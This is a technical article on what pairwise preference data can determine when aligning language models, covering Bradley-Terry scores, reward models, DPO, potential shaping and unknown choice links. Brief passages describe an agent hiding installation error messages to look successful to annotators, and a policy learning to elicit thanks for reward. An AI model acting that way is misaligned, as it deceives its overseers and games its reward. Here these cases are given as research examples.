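# What Preference Data Can Determine: Identifiability and Sample Complexity in Aligning Language Models

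## How language models are trained on comparisons

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response. It is first trained on text gathered largely from the internet, which makes it good at continuing text but not necessarily useful to the person who wrote the prompt. Developers therefore train it further on comparisons. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. Most of this work is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

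Learning from comparisons is a statistical inference problem. Annotators choose between responses, but nobody observes how good each response is. From many of these choices, the algorithm has to infer either a score for every response or, directly, a better set of response probabilities.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed that a learning system could infer its objective from pairwise preferences instead of numerical rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 in three steps: fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations, fitting a second model to human comparisons, and using reinforcement learning to raise the scores the second model gave the first model's answers. Comparisons are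 used because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

### One comparison

A comparison record consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator picked. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating this kind of training, uses this format. Liu and colleagues give a real record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a current source. The annotator picked GPT-4's answer.

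That label carries one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the second answer was, whether the annotator chose it for its accuracy or its caution, or whether the next annotator would have chosen it too. Everything else that training extracts from the record comes from assumptions about how annotators' choices relate to quality.

### From scores to win probabilities

The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It starts from a reward function r(x, y), which gives a number to response y for prompt x, and it makes the win probability, the chance that y beats y′, depend only on the difference between their numbers:

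P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Suppose three responses A, B and C to one prompt have scores 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability σ(1) = 73.1%, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) = 88.1%. A one-point lead means odds of e, about 2.72 to 1, and a two-point lead means odds of e², about 7.39 to 1. The odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C, so any two of these probabilities determine the third. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged.

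*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the model's several independent origins. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things forms an impression of each, with Gaussian noise, and picks the one with the stronger impression. A year later Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley-Terry formula, for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that removing an option should leave the relative chances of the remaining options unchanged. If people choosing among three options would pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, then without C they must pick A 60/(60 + 30), or two-thirds, of the time. When choices obey this axiom, each option can be given a positive strength so that its probability of being chosen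 is proportional to that strength. The strength is e^r, the exponential of the option's score.

Thurstone's story and the Bradley-Terry formula meet if the noise has a different shape. Let the annotator perceive r + ε for one response and r′ + ε′ for the other, where the two noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, under which ε falls below t with probability exp(−e^−t). The perceived value of the second response then falls below t with probability exp(−e^(r′ − t)). Multiply this by the density of the first response's perceived value at t, and add up over all t:

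P(y beats y′) = ∫ e^(r − t) · exp(−(e^r + e^r′) · e^−t) dt = e^r / (e^r + e^r′).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r gives σ(r − r′). Hamilton and colleagues take a rationale for the Gumbel shape from a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise tends to a Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of many stimuli, its noise commonly tends to a Gumbel. Nobody has shown that people judging chatbot answers form impressions in either way.

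The link function turns a score difference into a win probability, and the choice between these two links makes only a small difference. If the one-step win probability is 73.1%, as in the example, the two-step probability is 88.1% with the logistic link and 89.1% with the Gaussian link. Both links rest on a larger assumption, that each response has a single score. Economists have long made the same assumption about consumers, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) mentions choices between modes of urban transport as an early use.

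The noise can represent one person choosing inconsistently or different people holding different views. The formula is the same in both cases, but the fitted score means something different when annotators disagree for lasting reasons.

### Fitting a reward model, then a policy

The older of the two usual training methods has two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, an estimate of r. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over the records:

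loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. A reward model that scores the winner one point higher incurs a loss of 0.31 on that record. Scoring the two equally costs 0.69, and putting the loser a point ahead costs 1.31.

If only the new output layer is trained, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the pretrained network computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). Liu and colleagues note that training the reward model is then ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input.

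Suppose annotators favour y over y′ in 75% of comparisons. A reward model that implies a win probability q incurs an average loss of −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.75. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the fitted score difference therefore tends to log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, about 1.10, provided the reward model is flexible enough to represent it. The loss fits the win probability, and the link function determines the corresponding score difference.

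The second stage changes the language model itself. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, π(y|x), the probability it gives to response y for prompt x. Simply maximising the average score would push the policy toward whatever responses the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt the objective is

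average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers optimise this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps.

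On paper the objective has an exact solution. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of r in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the unique best policy. It reweights the reference policy's probability of each response by an exponential of that response's score.

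With the scores from before, and a reference policy that happens to favour the worst response, the reweighting looks like this:

| Response | Score r | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 17.9% | 3.7% |

Halving β doubles the weight on every score. A very large β would make the trained policy almost identical to the reference policy. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, the trained policy does too, however high the response's score.

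### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run this solution backwards. The equation

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it. As a way of computing rewards it looks useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only differences between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. In the table, at β = 1, log(0.529/0.20) is 0.97 for A and log(0.292/0.30) is −0.03 for B. The difference is 1, which is the true gap in score, and nobody had to compute Z.

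Replacing the reward difference in the logistic loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The only unknown left is the policy, so one can train the language model directly on the comparison records, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on records that the current policy still ranks wrongly. In tests on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO summaries 57%. These results are evidence that training directly on comparisons works. They are weak evidence about which method is better at today's scale, because the models had at most 6 billion parameters.

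The derivation depends on three conditions that people tend to omit when they describe the two methods as equivalent. It assumes that π can be any probability distribution, although a real network can represent only some of them, that π_ref gives every response a positive probability, and that the Bradley-Terry model is true. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption, with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. If no single score can reproduce the annotators' choices, DPO therefore has the same problem as a method that trains a separate reward model.

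### Three ways to get the wrong answer

A disappointing reward model can have three quite different faults, and more labels of the same kind cure only one of them.

A quantity is identifiable if the exact distribution of the data, which an infinite sample would reveal, determines it uniquely or up to a stated equivalence. The absolute level of the reward is not identifiable, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves all win probabilities unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing one response's reward in advance removes this freedom. Whether other ambiguities remain depends on which pairs the annotators compared. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, observe that much of the literature never formally defines identifiability, and they define it relative to a graph that links two items if someone has compared them. If that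 graph is connected and a constraint such as "the scores sum to zero" fixes the level, the scores are identifiable. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, even a million labels won't determine whether A is better than C.

The fitted model may instead be misspecified, meaning that the true win probabilities lie outside the set it can produce. Ten responses to one prompt have 45 pairwise win probabilities, but ten scores have only nine free numbers once their common level is fixed, so the Bradley-Terry model rules out most conceivable patterns of preference. Fang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as an example of this failure. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and annotators see each pair equally often, then the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair. These scores are identifiable, since infinite data would determine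 them up to a common constant, but their predictions are wrong for all three pairs. A proof that the data identify a reward therefore doesn't prove that the reward describes anyone's preferences.

Even when the data determine the answer and the model can express it, an estimate from a finite sample may be far from it. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single pair with a true win probability near one half, about 385 independent labels put the observed share within 5 percentage points of the truth with probability 95%. Getting within 1 point takes 25 times as many. No one labels each pair of language-model responses that many times, so reward models have to combine information across prompts and pairs through shared features. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the number of features and on which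 pairs the annotators saw. It also depends on how error is measured, because a reward estimate can be inaccurate for responses that a good policy never produces. With only three comparisons, a response that wins each with probability 75% has a 42% chance of winning them all, in which case maximum likelihood sets its score to infinity.

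## Which rewards and policies infinite data determine

In the most favourable case, all annotators share one reward function, choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and provide enough labels to reveal the exact win probability of every compared pair. Each win probability p then gives the difference in reward between the two responses, log(p/(1 − p)), so the data are equivalent to a list of these differences.

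Whether infinite preference data are enough depends on what one wants to compute from them. No number of labels can distinguish two rewards that would produce the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when this ambiguity matters. It is harmless for a given purpose if all the indistinguishable rewards lead to the same result. The data can therefore determine which policy is best without determining the reward.

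### The compared pairs must connect the responses

The scores of a prompt's responses are identifiable up to one additive constant if and only if a chain of compared pairs links every two responses.

To prove the positive half, pick a response y₀ and set its score to 0. Some path leads from y₀ to any other response y, and the score of y is the sum of the differences along that path. Those differences are all on the list, so y has only one possible score. For the negative half, suppose no line connects some group of responses to the rest, and add 7 to every score in the group. No compared pair has one member inside the group and one outside, so every difference on the list stays the same, and so does every win probability.

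Ten responses therefore need only nine well-chosen pairs. When the lines leave a gap, the loss is serious. Let annotators compare A with B and C with D, and let A and C each win with probability 73.1%. Then A scores one point more than B, and C one point more than D, but the gap c between D and B could be anything. With a reference policy that gives each response 25%, and β = 1, three possible values of c lead to these policies:

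| c = r(D) − r(B) | Scores of A, B, C, D | Best policy for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1, 0, −2, −3 | 69.6%, 25.6%, 3.5%, 1.3% |
| 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 36.6%, 13.4%, 36.6%, 13.4% |
| 3 | 1, 0, 4, 3 | 3.5%, 1.3%, 69.6%, 25.6% |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. The data fix the odds within each pair, but the combined probability of A and B can be 95% or 5%. A single comparison between a response from one pair and a response from the other would determine c. For example, if B and C tie, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Without such a comparison, a fitting algorithm will still return four scores, but its starting point or regularisation will determine c.

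Real reward models share parameters between responses, which can fill a gap without any new comparison. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the directions in weight space that change some score difference, as Liu and colleagues note. Suppose the only feature is the number of sentences, and A, B, C and D have 2, 1, 4 and 3 sentences. Comparing A with B is enough to give a weight of 1 per sentence, which puts C on top. That conclusion comes entirely from the assumption that only length matters, and nobody compared a pair that could have contradicted it.

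Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, state the condition in a form that covers both cases. If moving the parameters in some direction would change any score difference within a prompt, then the average squared change in the score differences of the compared pairs must be positive. When every response has its own free score, this is equivalent to connectedness. In the example, raising the scores of A and B while lowering those of C and D changes neither of the two compared differences, so the average is zero. The condition also fails if the model cannot distinguish any of the candidate responses, since comparing near-duplicates gives almost no information about how the parameters should move.

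### A different constant for every prompt

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links the scores for one prompt to those for another. The additive constant can therefore vary by prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) produce the same data for any function f.

Adding f(x) to the reward doesn't change the KL-penalised policy either. In the formula for the best policy, it multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) extends this invariance to rankings of several responses, and to training that rewards a policy for its randomness instead of penalising its distance from a reference.

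The constants do rule out any comparison of quality across prompts. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about medicine and 1 to an answer about programming, it doesn't follow that the medical answer is better. The data therefore provide no basis for averaging scores by topic to find a model's weak subjects, or for having the model decline whenever its best answer scores below a fixed threshold.

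The invariance can also fail in a conversation, where the policy influences which prompt comes next. Suppose f(x) is five points higher when the user's last message contains thanks. A policy trained to maximise total reward over the conversation would then learn to elicit thanks, although no annotator expressed a preference for it.

### The scale of the reward

The best policy depends on the reward r and the penalty weight β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling r has the same effect as halving β. Rescaling the reward with β fixed therefore changes the policy, unlike adding a constant to the reward.

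Under the assumptions so far, the data fix the reward's scale, because the link ties a win probability of 73.1% to a score difference of exactly one point. This requires knowing how sharply annotators choose. Suppose they pick y over y′ with probability σ(κ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))), where the choice sharpness κ is large for consistent annotators. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which treats learning from experts of unequal reliability, proves that win probabilities and score differences correspond one to one if κ is known and non-zero. If κ is unknown, the data determine only the product κ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). A developer who assumes κ = 1 when it is 2 will fit the reward 2r, and training at β = 1 will produce the policy meant for β = 0.5.

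In practice this may matter little, since developers can try several values of β and keep the one whose outputs they like. But a single β can't correct for sharpness that varies between prompts. If κ is 3 for arithmetic and 0.5 for poems, the fitted reward scales differences in arithmetic by six times as much as differences in poetry, and the trained policy moves further from the reference on arithmetic even though nobody chose that.

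*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) faces a more general version of the problem because its model learns a separate noise level for each response. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number then leaves every win probability unchanged. The paper resolves this with absolute information, namely the probability that a response's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If the value exceeds 0 with probability 84.1% and exceeds 1 with probability 50%, then under Gaussian noise its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Using the same thresholds for every prompt also removes the per-prompt constants.

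Annotators' inconsistency reveals the size of a difference in reward. If A beats B every time and B beats C every time, the data establish only the order of the three. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons leave the reward more ambiguous than noisy ones do, but they stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed logistic form.

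The order of the scores is enough to pick the best of several responses, but not to compute the KL-penalised policy, which depends on the gaps between scores, or to choose between uncertain outcomes. For example, scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 put A, B and C in the same order as scores of 2, 0.5 and 0. An even chance of A or C averages 1 in both cases, which is worse than B under the first scores and better than B under the second. Asking people to choose between such gambles would reveal the gaps. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, consistent choices among gambles determine the scores up to an additive constant and a positive factor, with no assumption about noise.

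### Whole sequences and single steps

A language model writes its response token by token, and a model acting as an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone judges the result. Reinforcement learning describes this with states (here, the text so far), actions (the next token) and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, in which action a leads from state s to state s′. The return G of a sequence is the sum of its step rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is at most 1. Annotators compare two complete sequences and choose the one with return G over the one with return G′ with probability σ(G − G′).

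*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument that the comparisons determine the optimal policy for the environment in which they were made. The logistic function is invertible, so the win probabilities determine the difference in return between any two sequences, and these differences determine every return up to a single shared constant. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average return, and adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy that is.

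They don't determine the reward for each step, because many step rewards add up to the same returns. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which ones. Attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 at states where a sequence ends, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a sequence from s₀ to sₙ, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the return becomes G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the sequence has ended and every starting state has the same potential k, all returns fall by k and no win probability changes. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation, called potential shaping, in 1999.

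Conversely, suppose R and R′ give returns that differ by the same constant k on every possible sequence. Fix an opening of n steps that ends in state s. The return of any sequence with this opening is the return of the opening plus γⁿ times the return of the continuation from s. The returns under R and R′ differ by k on the whole sequence and by a fixed amount on the opening, so they must differ by the same amount on every continuation from s. That amount depends only on s, so we can call it Φ(s). Comparing Φ(s) with its value at the next state gives the formula for potential shaping.

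Comparisons of complete sequences determine the step reward up to potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states. They don't constrain the reward on steps that can never occur. Language model comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so the starting potential can differ from prompt to prompt. This prompt-dependent potential is the function f(x) again.

A two-word answer is enough to see how misleading a step reward can be. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia, each word is one token, and γ = 1. Both rewards in the table agree on every full response:

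| Response | Last-word reward | Split reward |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely Canberra | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Probably Canberra | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Probably Sydney | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Definitely Sydney | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The split reward is the last-word reward shaped with a potential of 2 after "Definitely" and −1 after "Probably". Someone who inspected the split reward token by token would conclude that annotators like confident openings, but the last-word reward fits the same comparisons equally well without suggesting that.

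The trained policy provides another member of the family. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of an agent's action probabilities is always one of the step rewards that explain its behaviour. In the example, with all four responses equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, the log-ratios between the best policy and the reference are about 0.30 for "Definitely" and 0.64 for "Canberra" after it. The log-ratios for each response add up to its total in the table minus 2.05. One can compute these log-ratios for any DPO-trained model, but they do not measure what annotators thought of each token.

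Inferring a reward from behaviour instead of comparisons leaves the reward at least as ambiguous, because the potentials at starting states are also undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, well before it appeared in machine learning.

### When the step reward matters

The choice between the last-word reward and the split reward makes no difference as long as the trained policy works in the environment where annotators judged it, but several ordinary changes can make it matter.

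One is a new discount rate. At γ = 0.5, the last-word reward ranks the answers in the same order, and "Definitely Sydney" stays last, at 0. Under the split reward, "Definitely Sydney" is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and "Probably Canberra" is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so "Definitely Sydney" rises from last place to second.

The split and last-word rewards can also disagree when there is a change in what an action leads to. Suppose a filter in the deployed product replaces "Definitely" with "Probably" before the model continues, and each step's reward is looked up from the text so far and the token the model chose. Under the split reward, choosing "Definitely" earns 2, and "Canberra" after the filtered "Probably" earns 3. The total is 5 for a text worth 2, so further training would push the policy toward "Definitely", which users never see. The last-word reward still gives 2.

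Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem about changes of this sort. For any values chosen for the steps whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, some reward that fits the old data assigns exactly those values on average. The proof covers data that are unaffected by changing the reward in ways that preserve each action's average over its possible outcomes. Text comparisons are data of this kind, because appending a token has only one possible outcome, so those changes affect only steps that never occur. The theorem doesn't show how likely a badly wrong reward is. A trained network may generalise sensibly, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

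Better data can narrow the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward for every possible step would be determined if annotators also compared fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment. For example, "Definitely" should tie with an empty text under the last-word reward but beat it 88.1% of the time under the split reward. It is doubtful that people can make such comparisons as the theorem requires, since a reader who sees half an answer will probably judge it by how they expect it to continue. Collecting comparisons in several different environments is another option, and it is easier for annotators.

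Even the result about the optimal policy requires annotators to see everything that affects the return. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. An annotator who sees a clean log may believe that the installation worked. With unlimited data, the algorithm learns exactly how good each sequence looks to annotators. If the developers know exactly what annotators believe on seeing each log and correct for it, the comparisons still determine the return only up to a constant and a further ambiguity. This ambiguity disappears in some environments, but in others it is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies.

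### Preferences are easier to recover than utilities

Economists have studied the gap between choices and scores in a setting without noise. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider an experimenter who offers a subject a series of pairs of alternatives, such as bundles of goods or lotteries over money. After each choice, the experimenter picks an ordering of all alternatives that fits the choices so far. The published version is *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2021).

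If the subject's preference is continuous and the pairs eventually come close to every alternative, the infinite record of choices determines that preference. But the experimenter can choose an ordering that fits each finite record perfectly and still end up with a sequence that approaches indifference among all alternatives, whatever the subject prefers. So identification from infinite data doesn't guarantee that estimates from growing finite data approach the truth. They do if there is an objective direction of improvement, such as more money being better, and every ordering the experimenter considers respects it. Any sequence of orderings that fits the data then converges to the subject's preference.

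The guarantee is weaker for utility functions, which attach numbers to the alternatives. Some well-chosen sequence of utilities converges to a correct utility, but an arbitrary sequence may not. In an example like the one in *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), the k-th estimate assigns 5 + 2/k to A, 5 + 1/k to B and 5 to C. Every estimate ranks the three correctly, but the limit is 5 for all of them, so the ranking is lost. *Recovering Utility* shows that, for the standard models of choice under uncertainty, fixing the utility of the worst payoff at 0 and of the best at 1 prevents this. The two thresholds in the variance-aware reward model serve the same purpose.

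The logistic link also prevents the collapse. The k-th estimate would predict that A beats C with probability σ(2/k), which tends to 50% as k grows, contradicting the observed rate of 88.1%. Someone who keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, because the exact percentages seem too dependent on the noise model, loses this protection. The economists' solution is hard to apply to text, since there is no counterpart to "more money is better" that all readers of chatbot answers would accept. Chambers and colleagues note that such an agreed direction would be unreasonable to assume even for school places. Their 2023 theorem for noisy choices doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry model either, because it requires the better option to win with a probability that stays a fixed margin above one half. Under Bradley-Terry, that probability gets arbitrarily close to one half as the options become nearly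 equal.

### Choosing robustly among the rewards that remain

When several rewards are consistent with the data, most algorithms return one of them and optimise it as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of consistent rewards, called the feasible set, and choosing the action or estimate whose worst loss over that set is smallest. This quantifies how much loss the ambiguity could cause, whereas the test of Skalse and colleagues returns only a yes or a no.

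Suppose that the four responses in the two unconnected pairs all have scores between 0 and 3. Then A may be up to 2 points better or worse than C. A policy that always answers A can score 2 points below the best response, as can one that always answers C. The robust policy answers A or C with equal probability. It never loses more than 1 point on average, which halves the worst-case loss without any new labels.

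Lazzati and Metelli implement the idea for one task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, computes the largest and smallest differences in average return across the feasible set and reports the midpoint. In a small simulation, a person named Alice assigns values to objects on a three-lane road and gives the algorithm six pieces of feedback. The possible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reports 0.2, and the true difference is 0.39. Its worst-case error is 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be off by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers.

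With probability at least 1 − δ, the error exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case error by at most ε. The number of sampled sequences needed for this guarantee grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. This helps little for text, because every partial text is a state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

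Rob-ReL has other limitations. It treats each comparison as a strict constraint on the returns, so one mistaken label can exclude the true reward from the feasible set. The worst case also depends on bounds that the data don't supply. If the four scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 11 instead of 0 and 3, the even mixture of A and C could lose 5 points instead of 1. The smallest worst-case loss may still be too large to accept, in which case Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or settling for a weaker guarantee.

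| Target | What exact comparison data determine | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the responses to one prompt | All of them, up to one additive constant | Compared pairs connect all the responses; link known |
| Ranking of the responses to one prompt | Completely | Same |
| Scores across prompts | Nothing about the relative level | Needs absolute judgments, such as fixed thresholds |
| Scale of the reward | Completely | Choice sharpness κ known; otherwise only κ times the reward |
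| KL-penalised policy | Completely, for a given π_ref and β | Connected pairs and known scale; the policy doesn't influence later prompts |
| Return of a full sequence | Up to a constant, one per prompt if comparisons stay within prompts | Annotators see everything that affects the return |
| Reward for each step | Up to potential shaping; nothing about steps that cannot occur | Comparisons of fragments would remove the shaping |
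| Optimal policy, same environment | Completely | Returns determined up to a constant for each starting state |
| Optimal policy, new environment | Not in general | Safe if only old steps occur, with the same discount rate and end points |

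## What has to be assumed about how people choose

A win probability of 73.1% corresponds to a score difference of one point only under the logistic link, and the labels do not establish that annotators choose that way. Quite different models of how annotators choose can produce exactly the same win probabilities and still favour different policies, even when all annotators share one reward function.

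### An unknown link

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, construct an example with three outcomes. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The logistic link reproduces these numbers with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. So does a kinked link, which equals 0.5 + t for a score difference t between 0 and 0.3 and rises about half as steeply, with slope 0.516, after that. With scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 it gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 70%, 0.5 + 0.3 = 80% and 0.8 + 0.516 × 0.2 = 90.3%. (The formula in the paper is right only for positive differences. For a negative one, take 1 minus the value at the opposite difference.)

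Both sets of scores rank A above B above C, but they can disagree about whether a gamble between A and C is better than getting B for certain. B scores 0 under both links, so the gamble is better if its average score is positive. The paper puts 39% on A and 61% on C, and with those probabilities the example fails, because both links favour B. Wang and colleagues seem to have swapped the two numbers:

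| Link | Scores of A, B, C | Gamble as printed: 39% A, 61% C | Swapped: 61% A, 39% C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | −0.515 | −0.024 |
| Kinked | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | −0.105 | +0.005 |

After the swap, the logistic scores favour B and the kinked scores favour the gamble, which the paper also has the other way round. The example still shows that even exact win probabilities may not determine the best policy if the link is unknown. This matters for language models because a policy gives each response a probability, so every policy is a gamble over responses.

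The two links disagree only when the probability of A is between 60% and about 62%, but other links can disagree much more. If we assume only that the win probability rises with the score difference, then 70% and 80% show only that A is closer in score to B than B is to C. The difference could be 0.1 between A and B and 0.9 between B and C, with a link that gives win probabilities of 70% at 0.1, 80% at 0.9 and 90.3% at 1. The gamble would then need a 90% chance of A to match B. Depending on the link, the break-even probability can lie anywhere between 50% and 100%.

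Comparing more responses narrows down the possible scores. Under any increasing link, pairs with equal win probabilities have equal score differences, so a dense enough set of responses lets us measure larger differences in small equal steps. This determines the scores up to an additive constant and a positive factor, but it assumes that differences are the right thing to measure. Bradley-Terry odds are also ratios of Luce's strengths e^r. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and an annotator who values responses at their strengths and compares them by ratio would produce exactly the same labels. An even chance of A or C ties with B if we average scores, but is worth 4.19 against B's 2.72 if we average strengths. No number of comparisons between single responses can determine which average we should use.

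Some recent methods try to avoid assuming a known link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, maximises reward under a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from a reference. Doubling every reward then doesn't change the best policy, so the scale no longer matters. Instead of a known link, Kallus assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the best one. Win probabilities then depend on the responses only through an index computed from that policy's probabilities, much as DPO uses log-ratios. The link from the index to the choice can have any shape. The method searches for the policy directly and guarantees how close the learned policy is to the optimum, even when the index is not identifiable.

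*Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives up more and uses only the direction of preferences, on the grounds that recovering the true reward without the link is difficult, if not impossible. But direction alone can mislead when the alternatives are random. A draw from the 61% gamble beats B in 0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 20% = 50.5% of comparisons, even though B is better on average if the logistic scores are the true ones.

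### Comparisons without noise

Without noise, comparisons reveal only the order of the responses, so knowing the link doesn't help. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, again using two sets of scores that rank an even gamble differently. Their positive results therefore require a known link whose slope is at least some α > 0 over the whole range of possible score differences. Under those conditions, an algorithm can compare each new response with one fixed response, invert the link to get a reward, and pass that reward to an ordinary reinforcement-learning method.

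The logistic link satisfies the slope condition on any bounded range, but barely when the range is wide. Its slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, where the preferred response wins 99.3% of the time. A large difference is therefore almost as hard to measure as one where annotators always choose the preferred response.

One can still fit a reward to noiseless labels. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does so with a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Each label requires only that one total reward be at least as large as another, so many rewards fit the labels equally well, and the program returns one of them.

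### Strength of preference as rarity of contradiction

The Bradley-Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another from how rarely they choose the less popular one. The score difference is 2.2 if 10% of labels favor the less popular response, 4.6 if 1% do and 6.9 if 0.1% do.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a simple reason to distrust this. Two responses might differ only in that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one response might give accurate health information and the other dangerous advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better response in both cases, so the model assigns the two improvements about the same strength.

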